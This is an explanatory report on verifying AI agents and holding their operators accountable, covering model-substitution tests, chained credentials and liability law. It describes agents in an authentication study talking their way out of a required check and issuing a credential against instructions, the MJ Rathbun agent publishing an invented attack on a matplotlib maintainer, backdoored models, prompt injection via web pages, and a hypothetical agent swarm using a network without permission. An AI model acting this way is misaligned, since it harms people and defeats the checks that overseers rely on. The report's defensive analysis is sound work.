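The most repeatable model scored 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable. Answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average, so re-running can easily tell Haiku from a substitute but can barely do so for Kimi. The three models that reason before answering (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5) are all in the lower half, so re-running may work less well for newer models that do the same. The size of the study is unclear because the paper describes 100 prompts and ten repetitions for each of nine models, which would make 9,000 calls, but gives the total as 5,400.

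A single comparison is weak evidence. At 0.146, the best threshold for all nine models together, the rates of missed substitutes and false alarms add up to about 43%. Prose is harder to check than code because a model can phrase the same point in many ways. The average match between different models is 0.114, which is above the 0.10 threshold Zhou sets for prose, so an average substitute would pass, although Zhou describes the average as well below the threshold.

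More comparisons help. If 50 checks all pass, the formula for clean trials gives 99% confidence that a substitute would answer noticeably differently on fewer than 8.8% of requests. If the purchasing agent handles 1,000 requests a month, up to 88 could still go wrong unnoticed. With 200 clean checks, the limit falls to 2.3%, or 23 requests. An attacker who tampers with only one request in a thousand has about an 82% chance of escaping 200 random checks, so it makes more sense to re-run every request that led to a payment.

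The bound also requires every check to pass, which can lead a verifier to reject genuine agents. A genuine model that fails one check in ten because its outputs vary would pass 50 checks in a row only about 0.5% of the time. For such models, a verifier would have to accept some failures and compare the failure rate with the model's usual one.

Re-running caught the models in which Zhou had planted hidden triggers, and ten prompts were enough about 99% of the time. But the altered models' match with the originals was only 0.057, below the average for unrelated models, so the fine-tuning had evidently changed their ordinary answers a great deal. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could escape detection.

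The verifier also needs access to the same model version, which the provider may have retired by the time a supplier disputes an order ten months later. Somebody must have kept the original inputs, including whatever the agent's tools returned, because a new web search may show different prices. And if hidden text in a web page caused the declared model to pay a fraudulent shop, the same text will probably have the same effect when the model is rerun, so the answers will match and the hijacked agent will pass the check.

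### One uncheckable agent in a chain

Suppose the price-comparison sub-agent reports that the cheapest suitable shelving costs €1,700, but nobody can usefully re-run its model. The purchasing agent uses a highly repeatable model. A verifier re-runs that model on the sub-agent's report, gets the same order and concludes that the purchasing agent handled the report faithfully. The verifier still doesn't know whether the sub-agent's declared model wrote the report.

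Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem generalises this. A chain starts with the person who set the task and passes through each agent in turn. If one agent has no commitment to reproducible answers, nobody can verify that the output of any later agent comes from a legitimate chain, however repeatable that later agent is. The next agent may process its input correctly, but that input is unverified, and so is everything that later agents build on it. A missing record breaks the chain in the same way.

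The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it affects how to arrange a chain of agents. Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle and the least repeatable ones at the end, where no later step depends on them. If an uncheckable agent has to work in the middle, a checkpoint should follow it, such as a person's review or a second run of the same task.

The theorem concerns where a result came from, and an unverified result may still be correct. The purchasing agent could confirm the price of €1,700 on the supplier's website, which would repair the break for that one fact. It would be harder to confirm that no cheaper shelving exists.

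Uncertainty grows with each agent added to a chain, even an unbroken one. If five agents in a row have each passed 200 checks, the 2.3% bound for each agent means that something could go wrong in up to about 11% of jobs. Confidence also falls, from 99% that any one bound holds to about 95% that all five do.

### Testing for a substituted model

The software company can also be wrong about which model its agent runs on. If it buys access to a model through a reseller, the reseller can send some or all of the requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. The credential would then name the wrong model, even though everyone who signed it was honest.

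Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services 187 research papers had used. They tested eight advertised models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which software can reach one model). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends each endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints resembled a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

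A correct match did not guarantee quality either. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% on medical exam questions through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google.

The number of real mismatches among the 11 depends on how often LLMmap raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false alarm rate in a trial with known models, which would account for less than one of the 11. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) got five false alarms from the same tool on 16 honest endpoints, a rate that could account for most of the 11. The lower rate seems closer to the truth for this study, because LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints, and Fang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method.

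Fang and colleagues test a model with questions about obscure facts, such as little-known numbers, that the genuine model answers the same way every time. Some of the answers are wrong, which helps because another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. On six reseller platforms, the test flagged seven of 28 endpoints, and six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed the test on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one. Fang and colleagues stress that a flag shows a mismatch but not its cause.

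A reseller that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which requests random numbers because each model produces them in its own pattern. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a local copy of the advertised model to count the answers that the copy would have been very unlikely to produce.

| Test | Substitutions detected | False alarms |
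|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 95%, when the substitute answered every request | 3%, or 5 of 16 in the rival test |
| KBF | 155 of 155, when the substitute answered every request | 0 of 16 |
| IRIS | 85% on average, when it answered 30% of requests | 1.7% |
| *API-TAIL* | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, when it answered 10% of requests | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints |

The tests are cheap. An *API-TAIL* audit uses 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees, and the most expensive KBF audit cost $0.67. But *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it can't check the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that most prominent agents run on. In one setting, it also never detected substitution when the previous release of the same model answered 10% of the requests.

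Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which makes checking harder. Many quantise it, which means rounding its numbers to save memory. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that fingerprinting fails to detect quantised substitutes. IRIS is more sensitive and found differences within 14 of 15 pairs of providers advertising the same model. A credential that names a model should therefore also state the model's numerical precision, or testers will disagree about what counts as a substitute.

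A dishonest provider may also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. New questions that look like ordinary requests make this harder, though not impossible. The shelving supplier can't easily run any of these tests, because it deals with the agent and has no direct access to the model. The software company or the certifier would have to run them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of execution

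With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier would not need to trust a tester. The provider would prove that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input, without revealing the model's parameters or the text. BAID, the system that proves which program an agent runs, takes about 120 seconds to create such a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about a hundredth of a second to check it. A two-minute wait would hardly matter for a shelving order, so the bigger obstacle is the size of commercial models. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that current proof systems cannot formally verify even a model with 13 billion parameters.

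Zhou offers a proof that takes much less computation but covers only the last step of re-running, the comparison of the two answers. For answers of about 1,000 characters, it takes 174 milliseconds to create. The verifier learns that the answers match without seeing either of them, but has to trust whoever re-ran the model. The proof convinces only the verifier it was made for, which protects the firm's privacy but means the supplier could not use it as evidence in court.

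### Keeping the checks outside the model

All of these checks fail if the agent can skip them. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built agents that authenticate each other with W3C-format credentials. Ordinary software did the cryptography, but the language models ran the procedure, following written instructions about who should prove what and when. They tested this setup with several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in at least 840 runs.

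Many runs failed harmlessly, as when some models left out a field or misspelt an attribute while passing a credential along, which broke the credential's signature. But in one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that proof from one side was enough. One then issued the other a credential, against its instructions.

One incident in hundreds of runs with older models gives little idea of how often this happens. But it shows that an agent can negotiate its way out of a check when a language model is in charge of it, and an attacker's agent could keep asking other agents until one agreed. The remedy is to put the check in ordinary code that refuses the order if the proof is missing, whatever the agents have said to each other. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan a change in this direction, in which fixed software would exchange the credentials and the model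 would decide when to start a conversation and which credentials to share.

### Expiry, renewal and revocation

Every check describes the agent at one moment, and the agent can change afterwards. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes their tests once may later serve a different model. The sample credential for the purchasing agent lasts from 1 December to 28 February. If the software company swaps the model on 2 December and nobody checks again, the credential will be wrong for almost three months.

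An early expiry date shortens this period only if renewal involves a new check. In the workload identity systems that Otsuka and colleagues describe, an authority verifies properties of the running program before it issues each short-lived certificate. If a credential renews automatically without such a check, its renewal shows only that nobody has complained. Frequent renewal also makes agents depend on the issuer. If credentials last an hour and the issuer's computers are down for two hours, every agent it has certified will have to stop.

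Revocation deals with problems somebody has already discovered. Suppose a hijacker takes over the purchasing agent and the firm notices six hours later. The issuer updates its withdrawal list at once, but the supplier downloads the list only once a day, so it could accept the hijacker's orders for up to 30 hours. If credentials lasted an hour and the issuer refused to renew this one, the limit would be seven hours. The withdrawal also has to apply to the sub-agent, or the hijacker may keep acting through it.

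Regular audits also leave a gap between a substitution and its discovery. If the software company runs a weekly test that has a 69% chance of catching a reseller, it will take nearly a week on average to discover a substitution. With a false alarm rate of 6.9%, the worst that *API-TAIL* recorded, an honest reseller would also fail three or four times a year. A single failed test should therefore lead to a second, different test before anyone revokes the credential.

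How long a change goes unnoticed depends mainly on what changed. The table includes another check from *AgentDID*, in which two agents each hash their conversation so far and compare the results. This check would catch an agent that had restarted and forgotten an agreed price.

| Change | What reveals it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool | The hash of its tool list | Until its next request for access |
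| The agent loses part of a conversation | The comparison of conversation hashes | Until the next comparison |
| Somebody replaces the model | Re-running or a substitution test | Until the next audit, or several audits |
| Somebody steals the private key | Orders the firm doesn't recognise | Until the firm notices and the supplier updates its list |
| A web page misleads the agent | The log, or a complaint | Usually after the payment |

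The supplier can't shorten most of these delays, but it can often wait before doing anything irreversible. If it checks the withdrawal list again just before the lorry leaves, it will catch any revocation the issuer has published since the order. A shop that sells gift cards by email can't wait like this, so it needs fresh evidence at the moment of sale.

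## The accountable principal: who answers for an agent

The purchasing agent could order 12 packs of shelves instead of three even if there is perfect evidence that it matches its credential. The supplier then needs a person or company that will take its complaint, stop further orders and cover the cost of the return.

The word "principal" has different meanings in agency law and computer security. In agency law, a principal authorises an agent, such as a broker, who must act in the principal's best interest and whose actions can bind the principal, as Better Markets' *When the machine decides* explains. In computer security, a principal is anything that a system can identify and grant permissions to, including user accounts, servers and programs. The purchasing agent is a principal in the security sense, because the payment service recognises its key and lets it pay. A log that lists the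 agent as the principal might therefore satisfy a security auditor without identifying anyone the supplier could sue.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so liability for its acts has to pass to a legal person, such as a human or a company, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. It is also not automatically an agent in the legal sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition does not require an AI agent to have legal authority to act for anyone.

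For a credential, an accountable upstream principal is a legal person that put the agent to work or keeps it running, and that has agreed in advance to answer for what the agent does. Answering for an agent means explaining what it did, stopping it if necessary and putting right any harm it caused. Someone must also have verified the principal's identity, though the name can stay private until there is a legal claim.

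### Four questions about one order

Suppose the agent ordered too many packs because an update from the software company made it misread pack sizes. The supplier could ask four separate questions.

| Question | Answer for the shelving order | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | purchasing-agent:0417 | The agent's signature on the order |
| For whom did it act? | The firm | The firm's signed grant |
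| Who is responsible for the mistake? | The software company, and perhaps the firm for not checking | An investigation |
| Who is legally liable? | Probably the firm, which may then have a claim against the software company | A contract, a statute or a court |

A credential can provide good evidence of which agent acted and for whom, but it cannot show in advance who will be at fault for a mistake. It can record that the firm has agreed to be the first to deal with the supplier's complaint, even if the software company turns out to have caused the problem.

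The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* notes that current authentication and logging assume an identifiable human carries out each online action. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta calls it "attribution collapse" when nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on a person's behalf or instead of one. For example, an email from a finance director's account could be any of the three.

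Even identifying the agent can be hard. *How to Count AIs* imagines a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

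In the article, "thin" identity means tying each action to a human. "Thick" identity would sort AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise an agent itself. Holding a principal accountable requires only thin identity. The supplier can recover its costs from the firm whether the purchasing agent and its sub-agent count as one agent or two.

### User, deployer or developer

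The firm, as the user, is the obvious party to answer for the order because it chose the task, set the spending limit and gets the shelves. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. California's AB 316 also prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) treats the statute as one sign that the US generally holds the people and companies behind an agent accountable. But removing that defence does not settle which of them should pay, and the firm had no way to inspect the faulty update.

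The deployer can see the logs, halt the agent and probably pay compensation. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends changes that would let courts hold service providers liable, because providers are often best placed to compensate victims. A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. But Google was publishing its own summaries, whereas a company that hosts a purchasing agent could argue that the agent's order was part of its customer's business.

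The agent developer chooses the tools and standing instructions, so it can prevent faults that neither the firm nor the model company would see. A user's consent does not always protect the developer. In March 2026, a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that Amazon had not agreed to this. The case has since gone to appeal. It concerns access to a website, so it is only indirect evidence about who should pay for a bad order.

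Only the model developer can correct a fault in the model for every agent that uses it, but it may not know that a customer's customer has connected the model to a payment tool. The developer's legal liability is also especially unclear. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, particularly for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for legal changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

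Negligence, the usual basis for claims over accidents, requires proof that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether it is an adequate basis if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. For example, a developer might test its model as well as anyone could, and the model might still place one disastrous order in 100,000. The victim would bear the loss because nobody was careless. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would compensate the victim but would also make developers pay for harm they could not have prevented.

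Scholars disagree about how much liability law has to change. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises the common assumption that AI is too unpredictable for existing rules. The disagreement has practical consequences in the US. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, and that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

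### Naming more than one party

A credential could name several accountable parties, since each can prevent different failures. A policy brief from the think tank interface divides duties along these lines, making users responsible for how they configure an agent and developers responsible for safeguards against misuse. For the purchasing agent, the division might look like this:

| Failure | Party best placed to prevent it |
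|---|---|
| An employee asks for the wrong shelves | The firm |
| The host ignores a request to halt the agent | The deployer |
| The payment tool lets €20,000 through | The agent developer |
| The model invents quantities in many different products | The model developer |

The supplier who gets back nine unwanted packs cannot tell which of these happened, and each party has reason to blame the others. Srinivasan (2026) therefore wants legislators to specify how to divide liability when agents from several developers work together, and offers three possible rules.

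The rules give very different results for the shelving order. Say the supplier loses €1,000, and a court puts 20% of the fault on the firm, 70% on the software company, which has gone bankrupt, and 10% on the model developer. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole €1,000 from the firm, which then has to pursue the others. Under proportional fault, the supplier collects €300. The remaining option presumes that the developer of the agent in charge is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise, so the supplier would have to turn first to the bankrupt software company.

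For a counterparty, it seems best if one party answers for everything and the others are listed behind it for particular failures. The supplier can then settle with the firm, which can work out who was at fault because it has contracts with the software company and access to the logs.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code, and for six days nobody knew who was running it. The developer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate agents from their own computers.

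Willison (2026) recounts that the agent, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post from the matplotlib discussion. It later apologised, but kept submitting code to other projects.

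| Date in 2026 | What people outside knew about the operator |
|---|---|
| 11 February | An account name and signs that the agent used OpenClaw |
| 12 February | Nothing more; Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred |
| The following days | The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, but nobody had claimed it |
| About 17 February | An anonymous person, able to post on the agent's blog, said they ran it |
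| Afterwards | Shambaugh found clues to the person's location but did not publish them |

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given the agent little supervision, mostly in messages of five to ten words such as "you respond, dont ask me". They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

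Nobody can verify this account. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The post appeared eight hours into the 59-hour stretch, which Shambaugh considers good evidence of autonomy. The activity record suggests that software was doing the work, but an operator could have sent a single instruction at any point. Willison notes that it would be easy to prompt an agent into such behaviour, and according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*, the evidence points to a careless individual who directed the agent.

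The dispute hardly affects who should answer for the post, because in every version that is the person behind the account. It could affect liability, since courts often ask what a defendant knew or intended. The question of liability remained hypothetical because the operator stayed hidden and, as DiResta observes, never had to take responsibility.

With a credential, Shambaugh could have sent his complaint to a verified contact on the first day, and the operator could have stayed anonymous to him. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a design in which a registry ties each agent to a responsible legal person, while the people the agent deals with see only a pseudonym. Such a registry could also pass on complaints. The agent might then have stopped within hours, and an operator who expected complaints might have read its posts before they went out.

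The attack would probably still have happened. Anyone can run OpenClaw or publish a blog without a credential. If matplotlib had automatically rejected agents without credentials, it would have refused this agent too, and a refusal is what set off the attack.

### Testing the definition

An agent can keep running after the session that authorised it has ended. MJ Rathbun worked in a similar way, setting its own reminders so that it carried on between messages. An employee might tell the purchasing agent to watch for cheap shelving, then log out and leave the firm a month later. If the agent orders shelving after that, a definition based only on who gave the instruction would make the former employee accountable. The firm should answer for the order because it kept the agent running, so the definition also covers whoever keeps an agent running. An expiry date on the firm's grant would also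 let the supplier refuse an order from a forgotten agent.

An employee might also connect an agent to the firm's email and payment card without asking anyone. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, writing about consumers' agents, says responsibility will probably depend on how much authority the person actually delegated and whether the set-up created apparent authority, which means it gave outsiders reason to believe the agent had permission. If the employee's agent ordered from a supplier, the same test would favour the supplier if the employee normally does the firm's purchasing, and the firm if the employee works in the warehouse and has never ordered anything. Until the firm accepts the agent, the employee is the only candidate for accountable principal. If credentials become widespread, they might weaken suppliers' claims, because a supplier that accepts an order without the firm's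 signature would find it harder to argue that it had reason to trust the agent.

The definition is harder to apply when one agent serves two parties. A marketplace might offer an agent that buys for the firm and sells for the supplier. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that agency law presumes a clean delegation of authority from principal to agent, but this agent has two principals and cannot get the best price for both. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* warns that an agent with broad access to data can infer financial distress that a user never disclosed. The marketplace's agent could use the supplier's distress to negotiate a discount for the firm. The credential should therefore name the principal responsible for each promise. The firm answers for payment, the supplier for delivery, and the marketplace for how its agent treats them both.

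For a self-hosted agent, such as one that a hobbyist runs at home on an open model, the accountable principal under the definition is plainly the hobbyist. In practice, though, no company has checked the hobbyist's identity, has a second way to stop the agent or has money to pay a claim. The developer of the open model cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. An issuer could check the hobbyist's identity documents, but the other two protections would have to come from elsewhere.

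### From a name to accountability

The argument that naming a principal produces accountability depends on six premises.

1. The credential names the right legal person. An issuer can check a company against an official register, so this is fairly safe if the issuer is careful.
2. Investigators can connect the harmful act to that credential, which a single missing record can prevent.
3. The victim can reach the named person. *How to Count AIs* points out that principals may be dead, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction, and few suppliers would sue abroad over €1,700.
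4. A law or contract makes that person answer for this kind of harm. The gaps in liability law make this doubtful, but a firm can fill them for its counterparties by signing a promise to honour every order within the limit. The promise would not help a bystander such as Shambaugh.
5. The person can pay or otherwise put things right. A verified name is no evidence of this.
6. The prospect of having to answer makes the person more careful, and the extra care prevents harm. Chan and colleagues note that identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-sharing services, though this shows that passengers trust the drivers more, not that the drivers behave better.

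Compensation depends on every premise on the list except the effect on behaviour. If each of those five premises held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a victim would be compensated only about 59% of the time. Even when a lawsuit is hopeless, the shelving supplier can use a name to refuse further orders from a firm that never paid, and a marketplace can use it to ban the firm. Both measures work only if the firm cannot return under a new name.

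### Shell companies and empty accounts

A fraudster can defeat the arrangement without forging anything. They register a company, put €100 in its account and name it as the accountable principal. The issuer truthfully certifies that the company exists and has accepted responsibility. When the supplier demands payment, the company cannot pay, and the fraudster can register another.

Honest companies can cause a similar problem. A company with €5,000 might run an agent that has a 1% chance of causing €100,000 of harm. The expected harm is €1,000, so a €300 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But the company can lose at most €5,000, so its own expected loss is only €50, and skipping the safeguard is cheaper.

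A bond increases what the company stands to lose. The company deposits money with a third party, which uses it to pay victims if the company does not. With a €25,000 bond, the company would have €30,000 at stake and an expected loss of €300, equal to the cost of the safeguard. Any larger bond would make the safeguard the cheaper choice, but covering the harm in full would take a €95,000 bond. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in which an agent could itself have legal personhood if it had assets available to pay judgments.

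Bonds tie up money that small firms may not have. A working limit on the purchasing agent's total spending would keep its bond small, since €2,000 would cover every order the agent could pay for in the period. That bond would not cover the harm if the agent sent an email promising to buy 400 shelving units or attacked somebody's reputation.

Insurance costs less at the outset. The interface brief proposes that insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as in schemes for automated vehicles. The supplier would be paid without waiting for the firm, the software company and the model developer to settle who was responsible. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a credential could name an insurer among the parties that assume responsibility for an agent. An insurer that has to pay claims has good reason to check the firm's logs and limits before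 issuing a policy.

Insurers depend on accidents happening separately, and agents that share a model may fail together. An insurer covering 10,000 purchasing agents for €2,000 each might expect 20 claims a year, or €40,000. If an update to the model made all of them misread pack sizes at once, the claims could reach €20 million. The insurer would need enough reserves to cover those claims, or a cap on its total payments that leaves some victims unpaid. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so the insurance on a credential may not pay a fraudster's victim.

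Under fallback liability, the software company would have to pay the victim if the firm failed to do so within, say, 30 days. The software company would therefore have a reason to find out who its customers are before giving their agents a payment tool, which would make it harder for shell companies to get one. It would also have a reason to turn away new firms with little money, including honest ones. A self-hosted agent has no software company behind it, so its operator would probably need a bond or an insurance policy for the agent to be trusted as much.

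None of these arrangements gives a principal more control over its agent. *How to Count AIs* compares the problem to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The company can screen and supervise its staff but cannot foresee every crime, so the law also punishes the employee. For AI agents, the article proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp would hold its own money and computing power and would lose some of them if it had to pay damages. The article predicts that the AI systems in charge would take care because they need those resources to pursue their goals.

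The proposal is untested, and it assumes that AI systems will have lasting goals and respond to penalties much as companies do. A spending limit and a working stop control are more dependable for the purchasing agent because they work whatever the model's goals are. An A-corp with an empty account would leave the supplier in the same position as any other shell company, so it too would need a bond or insurance.

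## Linking each action to the principal

A credential that names the firm shows who has agreed to answer for the purchasing agent, but not that the agent placed a particular order or that the firm had allowed it to. If the firm denies ordering €1,700 of shelving, the supplier needs a chain of signed documents linking the order to the firm.

### One purchase, from grant to record

The firm has a credential showing that it is a registered company. Its finance manager has another, signed by the firm, that gives her authority over purchasing. She writes her instructions for the agent in plain language: buy furniture and office supplies, spend no more than €2,000 in December, and stay out of the payroll account. Software turns these into fixed rules, which she checks before signing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends this procedure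 because ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of permitted accounts, whereas a language model may interpret the same words differently in different contexts.

The signed rules are the grant, which specifies the agent's public key so that no other agent can use the grant. The purchase then produces the following documents. Their details are invented and combine features of several designs.

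| Document | Who signs it | What it states | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The finance manager | purchasing-agent:0417 may buy goods for up to €2,000 in total during December and may use one level of sub-agents | The agent, the supplier and the payment service |
| Sub-grant | The purchasing agent | The sub-agent may read prices for one hour; it may not order, pay or start other agents | The sub-agent, and any shop that asks for it |
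| Price report | The sub-agent | The shops it checked, their prices and the time | The purchasing agent |
| Order | The purchasing agent | The goods, the price, the delivery address, the supplier's challenge and a hash of the grant | The supplier |
| Payment instruction | The purchasing agent | The amount, the payee and a hash of the order | The payment service |
| Confirmation | The supplier | It accepts the order at €1,700 | The purchasing agent |

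The supplier's software checks the signatures, the challenge and the withdrawal lists as usual. It also works down from the company credential to the order, confirming at each step that the signer had the authority to sign, and at the end that the order falls within the grant. The supplier never sees the price report. If it later wants to know why the agent chose its shelves, it has to ask the firm for the log.

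The supplier also can't tell how much of the €2,000 is left. If the agent bought €600 of chairs on 3 December, the grant looks the same, but it no longer covers a €1,700 order. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) distinguishes a mandate's document, which stays fixed after signing, from its state, such as how much of a limit the agent has used. (GLEIF is the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which runs a worldwide system of company identifiers.) The payment service is best placed to check the state because it sees every payment.

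The log must be hard to rewrite afterwards. In *Agent Authenticator*, a design from November 2026, Ganesan (2026) has a separate program write an entry whenever it signs or refuses an action. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters the fifth of 20 entries, every hash from the fifth onwards changes. Each signed order carries the latest hash, so the supplier has its own evidence of what the log contained when the order was signed. The firm can still switch the program off, but that leaves a detectable gap in the log.

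### Rules for a sound chain

Authority should only narrow as it passes down the chain. Suppose a grant permits a set of actions A with a set of counterparties C, up to an amount L and until a time T, and allows d further levels of agents. The agent that holds it may issue a new grant only if

A′ ⊆ A, C′ ⊆ C, L′ ≤ L, T′ ≤ T and 0 ≤ d′ ≤ d − 1

where the marked letters describe the new grant. The price-comparison sub-agent may therefore get permission to read prices, because the purchasing agent has it, but nobody in the chain can give it access to the payroll account. Ganesan applies a similar rule to services, actions and expiry dates, and also forbids a sub-agent's keys from having weaker protection than the original mandate requires.

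The rule does not limit the sub-agents' combined spending. If the purchasing agent gives three sub-agents a limit of €2,000 each, every grant complies with the rule, but together the sub-agents could spend €6,000. To prevent this, either the payment service has to charge all their spending to the finance manager's original grant, or the purchasing agent has to divide its budget among them.

A limit on depth keeps the chain small enough to supervise. If every agent may start five others, three levels allow up to 155 sub-agents. Each level also adds another agent for an attacker to hijack and another signature for the supplier to check.

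An agent can pass on authority it has received, but its signature shouldn't count as evidence that a person exists, holds a position or has approved something. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get around the €2,000 limit by claiming that the finance manager had approved €5,000. In Ganesan's design, a claim of human approval counts only if the person's own device has signed that exact action.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is more permissive. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that the user signs an "intent mandate" with general instructions and later a "cart mandate" for a specific purchase. For tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions exactly. This is reasonable for routine orders, but the record has to show whether the user signed the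 cart mandate or the agent generated it. Otherwise, a court might conclude that the finance manager had personally approved these shelves.

Revoking a grant should end every grant below it. If the finance manager resigns and the firm withdraws her credential, her grant to the purchasing agent ends, and so does the agent's grant to the sub-agent. Purchasing then stops until a new manager signs, which may be inconvenient for the firm, but otherwise the agent would keep spending on the authority of someone who has left.

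Access is hard to revoke when agents can create passes on their own. In token exchange, an agent asks a central server for a narrower pass each time it uses a sub-agent. The server can refuse after a revocation, but every request takes time. Other formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow its pass without contacting anybody, so no server has a record of who holds the new passes. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for this reason. Services can alert each other to revoked access through the Shared Signals Framework standard, but this helps only if the service at the end of the chain receives the alerts.

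South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a pass. A hijacked agent that places one order a second could place 600 in the ten minutes before its pass expires. If the pass were good for only three orders, the agent could place only three, even if nobody noticed the hijacking.

### What the main designs bind

Some of the main designs link an agent's action to the user, while others link it to the company behind the agent or to the device that holds its keys.

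When an agent logs in with its user's password, the supplier's log shows only the user. With on-behalf-of delegation, the credential identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it, so the log can read "finance manager, through purchasing-agent:0417".

South and colleagues link an agent to its user with three signed tokens. The user's login provider signs an ID token that says who the user is. An agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two (for example, by their hashes) and states what the agent may do and when its authority ends. Because the delegation token refers to a specific agent-ID token, a thief can't attach it to a different agent.

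The distinction matters even when nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The portal treats the user as a doctor who is looking at the whole file, which includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes its diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it hasn't used all the information. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

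A link to a user is only as reliable as the login behind it. South and colleagues allow an agent to be linked to an email account, but a free email address would not identify anyone the supplier could sue. According to the OpenID white paper, existing login standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation and its user is present. They may fall short when an agent deals with other organisations, works long after its user has logged off or serves several people at once. The purchasing agent regularly deals with other organisations and often works when nobody is logged in.

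**The agent's provider.** Web Bot Auth lets a company that runs agents sign the requests they send to websites. In October 2025 it was a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The signature lets a website recognise the company's agents whatever network address they use, so it can let them in while blocking anonymous bots. The signature doesn't identify the user or show what the user has allowed the agent to do.

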